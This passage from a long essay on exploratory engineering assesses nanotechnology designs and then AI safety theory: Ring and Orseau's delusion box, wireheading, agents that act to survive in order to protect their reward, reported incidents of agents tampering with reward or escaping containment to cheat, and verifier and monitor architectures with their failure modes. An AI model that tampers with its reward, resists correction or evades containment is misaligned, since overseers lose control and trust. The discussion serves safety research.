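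Jones could imagine stiff machines working in a near-perfect vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero. But useful machines have to take in materials and deliver products, and a single stray molecule between two moving surfaces could start unplanned reactions. Simulations usually assume perfectly clean surfaces. David Forrest, then president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, replied that machines able to build with atomic precision could keep contamination out, but agreed that nobody had such machines yet. His answer may be right once such machines exist, but it doesn't explain how to keep contamination out while building the first one.

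Philip Moriarty, who moves atoms with probe microscopes, thought the wide choice of materials was an illusion. On many surfaces the atoms rearrange themselves as soon as they lose their neighbours, which ruins any plan that depends on their positions. Surfaces of diamond or silicon capped with hydrogen are among the few whose atoms stay in place. Jones added that a machine needs more than diamond. Drexler's electric motor, for example, uses two metals and an insulator, and Moriarty pointed out that metal atoms move around at room temperature. Hall preferred to make the wires from carbon, but he and Drexler were still discussing the details. Jones had this kind of gap in mind in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in Drexler's book but complained that many vital components remained "black boxes".

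Hall told the Nottingham audience that he knew of no "showstopper", meaning a proof that the scheme was impossible. The surface scientist Peter Feibelman replied from the floor that there were no "showstarters" either. Moriarty wanted to see someone use a mechanical tool, without an electric current, to pull a hydrogen atom off a hydrogen-capped silicon or carbon surface. This was the most basic step in the scheme, and nobody had yet done it.

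### The 2006 review

The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an official opinion on molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without outside guidance. The National Research Council answered in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of American nanotechnology policy. Its committee considered self-assembly feasible for making materials and simple devices, and then discussed Drexler's factories.

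In a footnote on AI Prospects, Drexler writes that the committee "endorsed the soundness of its physical principles" and called for a research programme. The first claim goes further than the chapter. The committee wrote that the technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", and it identified no errors in them. But it found the feasibility of the ideas difficult to evaluate, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts. To build large objects, the machines would have to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy. The committee concluded that their error rates, speed, efficiency and range of possible reactions "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", although *Nanosystems* consists largely of such predictions.

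Drexler is more accurate on the second part. The committee wanted researchers to define basic experimental steps and proof-of-principle studies, and it favoured funding researchers who could produce demonstrations linked to the theory. It also said that the existing arguments were not yet a research plan, since showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. Foresight Institute's sympathetic account, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, includes the warning that the reliability of such systems is very difficult to predict. A decade earlier, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995), in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, had judged the field too immature for a credible road map.

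The committee suggested that Drexler's work might belong to the tradition of Tsiolkovsky, and also mentioned studies of space elevators. Both comparisons are fair, but rockets like those Tsiolkovsky proposed have flown, while no one has built a space elevator.

### Placing atoms

Scientists had been moving atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler's group at IBM spelled out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. But xenon barely sticks to anything, and machine parts need strong bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical contact to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put them back, at 78 kelvin. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article sympathetic to Drexler, the more fundamental question was whether such chemistry could become predictable enough for manufacturing. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope is a poor tool for this because the atoms at the end of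 its metal tip are often unknown and can change during the work.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reversed the usual roles of probe and sample in a scanning tunneling microscope. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used a probe that ends in a flat silicon crystal and scattered tall molecules over the surface below it. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule produces an image of the probe, so the experimenters can see the atoms they are about to work on. Each molecule stands on three legs and has two carbon atoms at the top, capped by an iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a reactive end.

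To pull off a hydrogen atom, the team lined up the molecule with it, set the voltage to zero, and moved the probe 200 picometres (0.2 nanometres) closer. They then took an image, and if nothing had happened, they went 50 picometres deeper. They calculated that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer at first but shrinks to zero as the gap closes. The hydrogen came off alone in 27 of 28 trials. This was the experiment Moriarty had asked for twenty years before, done on silicon.

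Building also requires adding atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) removed two hydrogen atoms from a chosen place on the probe and got a molecule to deposit its pair of carbon atoms there, at 4 kelvin. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and they made four-atom chains by adding second pairs on top of earlier ones.

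| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 70 percent chance of finishing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake. At a 93 percent success rate per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake is about one in 1,400. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has 4 million atoms, according to Rintamaki, so placing them two at a time would take 2 million steps. A 50 percent chance of a perfect arm would require a failure rate of about one in 3 million, roughly 190,000 times lower than in the first row of the table. Builders who can repair mistakes can tolerate a higher failure rate. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026),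 researchers at the same company picked up a stray silicon atom left behind by an earlier step, a small beginning of error correction.

Their paper also bears on sticky fingers. When the molecule touches the probe, its carbon pair is bonded to a germanium atom on one side and a silicon atom on the other, so a bond has to break as the molecule and probe pull apart. Blue and colleagues calculated energies of 5.213 electronvolts for the bond to germanium and 5.184 for the bond to silicon, and they warn that this difference of about half a percent is too small to predict the outcome. On bare silicon the molecule left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Cowie and colleagues' figures for similar bonds also make the germanium bond very slightly stronger. A designer who relied on those figures would have expected the carbon to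 stay on the tool, but on the surface capped with hydrogen the germanium bond nearly always broke. Cowie and colleagues' fuller simulation of the whole junction gives the right answer.

The designers then increased the margin by replacing the germanium with carbon, which raised the strength of that bond to 5.488 electronvolts. They also shortened the legs. The new molecule kept its carbon and pulled out silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. So fingers can be sticky, as Smalley said, but he was wrong to think that designers could do nothing about it.

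One reason for caution about the experiments is that everyone who wrote the two newest papers works or has worked for the company, which has filed patents. They include Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for such machines for decades. The data behind Blue and colleagues' paper are not public. The teams identify the products by comparing microscope images with simulations, which is reasonable but indirect. The results are also far from a factory. None of the experiments ran at room temperature or made a moving part, and the operators stopped to take an image after every small approach, whereas Drexler proposes a million operations a second. Of the five milestones Rintamaki lists, the first, any mechanical synthesis at all, is done, and the second, a three-dimensional structure, has begun. The other three are a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see.

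### No dates in the physics

In the critique on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disputes his timing. Drexler's calculations describe the limits of technology but give very little indication of how fast it will reach them. Hanson points out that they are consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries until it reaches those limits, and equally consistent with growth slowing tenfold and continuing for millennia. His own guess rested on a feeling that the field had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in 27 years. At a steady pace, that would leave between about 60 and 240 years. The range is so wide because nobody knows how to measure how far the field has come.

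Hanson also finds no argument in Drexler that the change would be sudden. A finished nanofactory might work very fast, but jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, and their speed did not let the first industrial nation conquer the world.

A sound design can also go unbuilt for a long time. Freitas and Merkle give the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculator, the Difference Engine, in 1821 and had detailed plans for a programmable computer, the Analytical Engine, by 1834. He completed neither. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science found that the Analytical Engine was incompletely specified and its cost unknown, and advised against building it. In 1991 historians built a complete Difference Engine, and it worked. Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from about 2,600 telegraph relays in 1941, and Freitas and Merkle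 believe engineers could have done the same in the 1850s. If they are right, the delay came from a lack of interest and imagination, which nobody could have discovered by physical calculation. Still, the incomplete specification was a good reason for the committee to withhold money, and nobody has yet shown that the Analytical Engine would have worked.

Epoch AI proposes estimating when a technology could be developed by adding assumptions about the workforce. Researchers would define the technology exactly, assume a given number of AI workers with given abilities and speed, and estimate how long they would need to develop it. The writers know of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for solar power that robots could build. He finds that this solar power could double within weeks. Such an estimate still depends on its assumptions, but readers can see which ones to dispute.

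### A sample of famous cases

Epoch AI's writers cite Tsiolkovsky and Clarke against the complaint that exploratory engineering never works. They admit that they chose these examples to make their point, and that the record might look "far less rosy" if all the failures were included.

Forgetting failures can make hypothetical designs look much more reliable than they are. Suppose people published 100 serious designs and 10 proved right. Historians might remember eight of the successes, because the machines exist and somebody asks who thought of them first, but only one in twenty of the failures. They would then remember eight successes and four or five failures, so the method would seem to work about 64 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the bias. The ramjet is an exception, a failure remembered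 partly because of science fiction.

Luu ran into the same problem with forecasts in *Futurist predictions*. He started with a set of futurists that someone else had chosen, and all of them had poor records. To compare good methods with bad ones, he had to add forecasters he remembered as successful, and he warns that this may bias the comparison. His result is about forecasts and doesn't apply directly to designs, but it shows how much the answer can depend on who chooses the examples.

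One success shows that a calculation on paper can be right about a machine decades before anyone builds it, and the ramjet shows that a design can balance its energy and momentum and still fail. These cases don't show how often a new design will turn out to be sound. To estimate that, someone would have to collect every design from, say, twenty years of an engineering journal, grade each on its structure, models and margins without knowing whether it worked, and then look up what happened. Many would still have no result because, like the Analytical Engine and the molecular assembler, nobody has built them or proved them impossible.

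## Proofs about mathematically specified AI systems

If a set of equations completely defines an AI system, a mathematician can prove what the system would do, and others can check the proof, long before any computer could run it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, counted this work as exploratory engineering, but admitted that they were stretching Drexler's definition. Drexler works from physical law to what a device could do, whereas they work from an agent's mathematical form, such as its rule for choosing actions, to how anything with that form would behave.

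Engineers mostly assess the safety of an AI system by testing it or by using formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking a program against stated requirements. Both approaches need a particular system, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted warnings about whole classes of systems that did not exist yet. They accepted that the theory might never lead to a useful design. Their precedent was a 1973 article in which Butler Lampson used a theoretical model to identify the confinement problem, the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. This gave security researchers a definite problem to work on.

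### An agent in three equations

Muehlhauser and Hibbard concentrated on relatives of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation, part of which is a reward between 0 and 1. A chess computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, and AIXI does much the same for every computable way the world might be. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give a general form of the rule:

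next action = arg max over *a* of *v*ₜ(*ha*)

*v*ₜ(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*ₜ(*hao*)

*v*ₜ(*h*) = *w*(*t*, |*h*|) · *u*(*h*) + max over *a* of *v*ₜ(*ha*)

Here *h* is the history of all observations and actions, and |*h*| is its length in steps. Adding an action *a* gives *ha*, and adding the next observation *o* gives *hao*. *v*ₜ is the value the agent assigns when it decides at step *t*. In the first line, the agent takes the action with the highest value. In the second line, the value of an action is the average value of the histories that might follow, weighted by ρ(*o* | *ha*), the probability the agent gives to each observation. In the third line, the value of a history is its utility *u*(*h*), between 0 and 1, multiplied by *w*, which sets how much utility at that step counts, plus the value of the best next action, and so on into the future.

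In AIXI, *u* is the latest reward, and *w* is 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 beyond them. The probabilities come from computer programs. Each program *q* is a possible world that takes in actions and outputs observations. AIXI discards every program that conflicts with the history and weights each remaining program by 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is its length in bits.

Suppose two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the agent presses the left button, the shorter program predicts a reward of 0.6 and the longer one predicts 0. If it presses the right button, the shorter program predicts 0.5 and the longer one predicts 1. Looking one step ahead, the agent values left at 0.53 and right at 0.56, so it presses right. If it then receives 0.5, it can discard the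 longer program, and it presses left next time.

No computer can run AIXI itself, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude it from exploratory engineering, much as Drexler excludes perpetual motion. They allow only variants that assume a world containing a finite amount of information, which a computer could in principle handle. They add that the results below do not depend on infinite computation. Ring and Orseau are less strict and use uncomputable agents to study the limits that computable ones might approach.

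A computable agent may still be impossible to build. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, an agent that looks 20 steps ahead faces 10^40 futures. A machine that examined 10^18 of them every second would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to get through them all. An approximation that samples futures at random can play Pac-Man, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts see no route from there to human-level AI.

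### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau used this framework to study agents that can control their own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a "delusion box", which runs a small program on each observation from that world before the agent receives it. The agent writes this program as part of its action, and the program initially leaves the observations unchanged. Real counterparts would be a robot that can reach its own camera, or software that can edit the file holding its score.

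They then compared four agents that follow the same rule but have different utility functions and time horizons.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
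| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent takes a few lines. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. By setting the reward to 1, it can expect at least *P*, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. By ignoring the box, it can expect at most *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a full reward in any world without a box. Using the box is certainly better once

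*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 percent sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If three fake observations would satisfy the goal and the real job takes ten steps, it will use the box once *P* exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128.

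The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a box whose output it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an ideal version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all have rigorous proofs. They also assume that each agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

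"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. That is reasonable if the only worry is that an agent will manipulate its observations to increase its utility. But a knowledge-seeking agent's utility function places no value on people, so the agent could harm them in experiments that teach it a great deal.

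In a second version of the model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action and gets no reward. With the box set to 1, a reinforcement-learning agent receives full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact. It therefore has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to survive, although nobody gave it that aim. Engineers who tried to correct such an agent would threaten its reward.

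### Hibbard's and Dewey's remedies

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that Hibbard found a way to avoid it in 2012, under three conditions:

1. The agent has some knowledge of its environment in advance.
2. It has a utility function instead of a reward signal.
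3. The utility function refers to the agent's internal model of the environment.

A cleaning robot whose score depends on its camera image can get a perfect score by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. If the score instead depends on the state of the floor in the robot's own model, the photograph does not help, because the model predicts that the floor will stay dirty.

The agent's safety then depends on how accurate its model is. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a page on Hibbard's website, concedes this but argues that an inaccurate model would cause simpler disasters first, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is true of large mistakes, but a robot with a slightly wrong idea of "clean" could work for years without anyone noticing.

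According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, Daniel Dewey showed that AIXI-like agents will generally find and alter whatever produces their reward, for instance by replacing the people who reward them with a machine that gives more reward. He proposed "value learners", which assign probabilities to different possible human preferences, update those probabilities as evidence comes in, and choose the action that does best on average. The designers no longer have to write down the preferences, but they still have to define what counts as evidence of them. For example, if they count every recorded "yes" as approval, the agent may have a reason to make such recordings itself.

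### From a class of agents to a trained system

Ring and Orseau's argument applies to every agent that meets its premises. If a designer proposes a powerful reward maximiser that can reach its own reward channel, a critic can therefore ask which premise the design does not meet.

A trained model may violate several of the assumptions behind these proofs. The theory includes the utility function in the agent's definition, but developers use rewards to adjust weights, and the finished network need not contain any rule for maximising reward. It might have learned to do the task, to please whoever grades it, or to seek the score itself, and all three could have earned the same rewards in training. Developers cannot use the theorems to determine which of these happened.

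There is some evidence of similar behaviour in real systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) cite a developer that saw one of its models try and fail to tamper with its reward. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks. These cases resemble the delusion box, but they do not show that the models were reward maximisers of Ring and Orseau's kind, because a model could also have learned to cheat from human writing.

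The original AIXI also stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with a hypothetical agent named Emmy, who is made of the same material as her surroundings and might accidentally create other optimisers within herself that work against her goals. Changing such premises can overturn results. In another paper, mentioned by Muehlhauser and Hibbard, Orseau and Ring showed that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts partly at random can sometimes beat the most intelligent possible deterministic one.

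### Proposals that check an explicit model

Other researchers propose systems in which a capable and perhaps untrustworthy AI suggests a plan, and a separate part of the system checks it against a world model, an explicit description of how the environment responds to actions. With this design, they try to avoid having to prove anything about the inside of a trained network.

David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, sketched a version of this in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Information moves through it as follows:

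1. Representatives of the people affected agree on which principles and outcomes to negotiate about.
2. AI "modellers" turn scientific data into a formal world model. People review the changes, much as programmers review code, and some modellers search for events that the model allows but that would surprise a human.
3. AI "elicitors" help people state their wishes in the language of the model. Some of these look for outcomes that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would reject.
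4. A training program searches for policies, or rules for choosing actions, that do well in the model. A verified simulator confronts each candidate with ways it could go wrong.
5. A solver selects a policy that strikes a bargain between the stakeholders, who read reports about it and decide whether to deploy it.
6. The deployed policy makes high-level decisions and passes detailed work to short-lived policies with narrow tasks.

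Where scientists are unsure, the world model contains a range of possibilities. If a valve's failure rate could be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent, the plan has to be safe at every rate in that range. The architecture has much in common with the one in Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which separates roles that models of any ability could fill.

The proposal assumes that people can understand a sufficiently accurate world model, that they can state conditions that make catastrophe unlikely, that a computer can check policies against both, and that a time limit can stop a policy from locking in its results. Davidad expects that if one of these assumptions is false, people will find out before deployment, and the project will fail without causing a disaster. This seems right if the checker never finishes, but a world model with an important gap could pass every review.

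Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the approach in a programme called Safeguarded AI. By March 2024, davidad thought his thesis for that programme had made the original post largely outdated, though he still regards Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. When the AI system produces an output, such as a DNA sequence for a laboratory to synthesise, the world model predicts its effects, for example by relating molecular structure to disease. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof that the output meets the specification, or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, before the output can be used. After deployment,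 monitors look for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they find any, hand control to a backup system. The backup must be able to reach a safe state, because simply switching off an AI that is driving a car at speed would not be safe.

The guarantee applies whether or not anyone understands the AI that produced the output. Its strength depends on the quality of each part. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from none at all, through black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts, to models proved consistent with physical law. They rank verifiers on eleven levels, from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for people to read. They consider the guarantee strong only at the top three verifier levels, which all give definite limits after a finite amount of work.

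### A predictor that does not act

Bengio and colleagues want to build Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One neural network receives observations and proposes theories of cause and effect. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, and the prior halves with every extra bit of the theory's length. The theories then generate artificial examples to train a second network, the inference machine. A user supplies a question and a possible answer, and the inference machine estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories.

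To guard another AI, the system works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them, and blocks the action if this probability is too high. Averaging over theories can change the decision. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is two bits longer, so they have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. An action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm under the shorter theory and a 40 percent chance under the longer one. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent. The weighted average is about 8 percent, enough to block the action under most sensible limits.

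A system that only predicts can still influence the world. A published election forecast may affect the result, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They would also start a fresh copy for every question, with no memory of earlier ones, and reject questions with contradictory premises, for which any probability would be equally correct. They argue that theories that include a hidden agenda would be outweighed by simpler ones, since ten extra bits of instructions cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

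These arguments describe an ideal solution to the training problem. More computing power should bring the networks closer to it, but Bengio and colleagues accept that no real network will reach it. The inference machine is learned, so its developers know what solution it should converge to but not how close it is to that solution. A search can also miss a good theory, and researchers have so far used these methods only on short theories in narrow fields. The guardrail needs to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

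Bengio founded the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to pursue the idea, with 40 million dollars from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The same article describes the system as still under construction. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has made a formal safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for a non-agentic AI that can block other models. In September 2026 Canada and Germany jointly promised LawZero up to 300 million dollars, according to a press release, PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

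### When the model leaves something out

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one in a million chance of causing harm, according to the world model. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits something decisive. In the worst case, every such omission leads to harm, so

*P*(harm) ≤ 1/1,000,000 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000

Better science that reduced the chance of a decisive omission to 1 in 10,000 would cut the total almost tenfold, whereas using better mathematics to lower the proof's figure to one in a billion would cut it by only about a tenth of one percent. Someone has to estimate the chance of an omission from the record of similar models, because the proof can't supply it, and for a new kind of system there may be no record.

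The risk also grows over time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan with *n* steps and a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. If the plan is safe according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. They suggest deploying systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each renewal.

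A powerful search makes the model's mistakes more dangerous, because it tends to find them. If one plan in 1,000 exploits an error that makes it look better than it is, a search through 10,000 plans will find about ten such plans and rank them near the top. Bengio and colleagues call these plans "false treasures". The 1 in 1,000 chance must therefore apply to the plan that the search selects, which can be much riskier than a plan chosen at random. Davidad's ranges are meant to help, since a plan that exploits an error in one version of the model should fail in another, but this works only if the range includes a version that is right about the relevant detail.

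### Objections to the models and specifications

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need accurate predictions, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be too. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

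The second reply is the weakest because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan it might approve. The attacker's predictions may also be encoded in a network that nobody can interpret. The third reply is correct, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Reading one row of a memory chip many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows, whereas a proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps whatever a program stores there. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs down to processors and sensors and adding circuits that reveal tampering. This would close the known gaps, though each new proof would rest on its own physical model. They also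 note that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

People are harder to model than chips. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. The set is hard to choose. If it allows pedestrians to do anything at any moment, a car can be proved safe only while it is parked. A proof that assumes pedestrians always obey the signals would not hold on a real street, where some of them don't.

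Writing the specification is a separate problem. To forbid a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice, designers must define harm and model what every listener might do with the advice. If the rule instead forbids advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, they need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Designers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a strong optimiser may reduce complaints without reducing harm.

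Davidad answers that a specification need not cover everything people value. It could rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a basic minimum, as laws do. To the objection that people struggle to judge even a few hundred lines of formal text, he replies that Google's engineers have reviewed several billion lines of code. But reviewers of ordinary code also learn about errors when programs crash, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find the errors in a definition of catastrophe.

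Narrower specifications avoid much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

### What automated proof makes easier

In 2024, writing formal proofs about even simple software took experts a great deal of work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI systems can now do very difficult mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximation, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described the release that month. People do not need to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a checker can be a few hundred lines of code that they can read.

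This removes much of the bottleneck in finding proofs. It does not guarantee that the statement to be proved is true, that a proof about a network with a trillion weights would be short enough to find, or that the statement is the right one. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Unique Games Conjecture meant long before anyone proved it, but for a robot factory, writing a statement that means "nobody gets hurt" would be most of the work. AI can help by suggesting specifications or finding cases in which two of them disagree, but people still have to decide which one they meant. In the calculation above, automated proof reduces the one in a million figure but leaves the 1 in 1,000 figure unchanged.

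### The six tests applied

The six design tests give different results for the two families.

| Test | AIXI-like agents | Proposals with a world model and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Structure specified | Yes, completely | Roles specified, but not the learned models that fill them |
| Behaviour derived from validated models | Follows from definitions; no validated link to a trained system | Possible for hardware; much harder for people and economies |
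| Margins larger than model error | Unknown for practical approximations | Only if a decisive omission is very unlikely |
| Parts fit together | Not as a machine: even the version with its code in the world needs an infinitely fast computer | Unproven: a model detailed enough to trust may be too large to check |
| Function and conditions stated | Yes | Yes, as part of the method |
| Refuting finding named | A counterexample to the argument | A failure of one of davidad's assumptions, or a guardrail that gets worse with more computing power |

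AIXI-like agents are well suited to mathematical analysis but impractical to build. This limitation is a bigger problem for claims that a design is safe than for warnings, because a warning only has to identify a danger that designers should rule out.

For proposals with a verifier, the result depends heavily on the task. A synthesiser that must refuse a fixed list of sequences has a short specification, and its world model has to cover only its own software and hardware. One forbidden sequence in the output tray would refute the claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also include a much more ambitious example, an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate and verifies that they will not damage ecosystems. Average temperatures are easier to predict than the weather that Szabo excluded, but nobody has a validated model of how every ecosystem would respond, so this proposal fails the second test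 for now.

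## Comprehensive AI services examined as a design

In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), safety would come mainly from how developers divide up the work. Drexler, who proposed the model, had decades of practice in hypothetical design, so CAIS is a good test of whether an AI architecture can be a design in the way the two-stage rocket was. He wrote the 2019 report as a series of online documents between late 2016 and late 2018, largely in answer to people who worried about "AGI agents". By this he meant single systems with artificial general intelligence that pursue goals in the world and improve themselves until they far exceed human ability.

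### What the model claims

People would want a general AI because it could take on new tasks, and Drexler treats that ability as one more service. Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads a new kind of scan. Development services discuss the hospital's needs, propose an implementation, train it, test it and later upgrade it. The hospital receives a program that reads scans but can't develop new programs. If development services can do this for any task, the whole pool of services is as general as an AGI agent, although no single system in it needs to be. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS is in effect equivalent to "general" in AGI.

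The same reasoning applies to AI research. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks of AI researchers, which speeds up AI's own improvement. This doesn't require any system to rewrite itself, because one system can help build a better one, as a lathe can make parts for a better lathe. Other services develop the services that develop AI, a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

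This process does not require an agent with open-ended goals, though developers can build one. Such goals matter because almost any long-term aim gives a system reasons to stay in existence, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. A system that only has to translate one page gains nothing from doing these things.

Many capable services might still act together as one large agent. Drexler answers with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The theorem applies to one agent at a time. Suppose three planning services rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB. By majority vote they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, though each service's own ranking is consistent. The example shows only that a group need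 not behave as a single agent. Whether a particular group does depends on how its members are connected and what developers reward.

Drexler says the model both describes how developers already build AI and prescribes that they continue. A design argument mainly supports the prescription, by showing that developers who build AI this way can have the capability without the danger. Drexler's statement that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" is a claim about incentives, which needs other evidence. He also expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later disclaimer in which he says the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

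### A service that designs things

The part of the 2019 report closest to an engineering drawing describes a service that helps people design things. Drexler chose this task because it looks dangerous. The system has to model the world, make plans and talk to people, and the classic accounts of a superintelligent adviser that manipulates its users involve the same three abilities. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. In his architecture the work would go roughly like this:

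1. A conversational interface takes in what the council says, along with sketches and references to earlier bridges. It produces an informal description, such as a bridge about 40 metres long that wheelchairs can use and that costs little to maintain.
2. A second system turns the description into a formal specification, with a maximum slope and a minimum load. It goes back to the council with questions, since precise requirements often expose something that nobody had thought to mention.
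3. A generator proposes designs, a simulator predicts how each would behave, and a scorer compares them with the objectives and constraints. Some constraints are tacit, such as not dripping rust on the boats below. The cycle repeats many times.
4. The service stores useful new designs in a shared library, in abstract form, for later jobs.
5. Other AI systems screen the results and compare them with competing designs. The council chooses one and has it built, and developers use experience with the finished bridge to upgrade the service.

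People state what they want, answer questions and make the final choice. Drexler regards this oversight as part of the product, because a good design tool has to elicit what its client wants. He would support the oversight with models that predict human approval and disapproval, trained on news, fiction, law and other records of how people react. These models could flag a concern the council had forgotten, or drop an option that almost everyone would hate.

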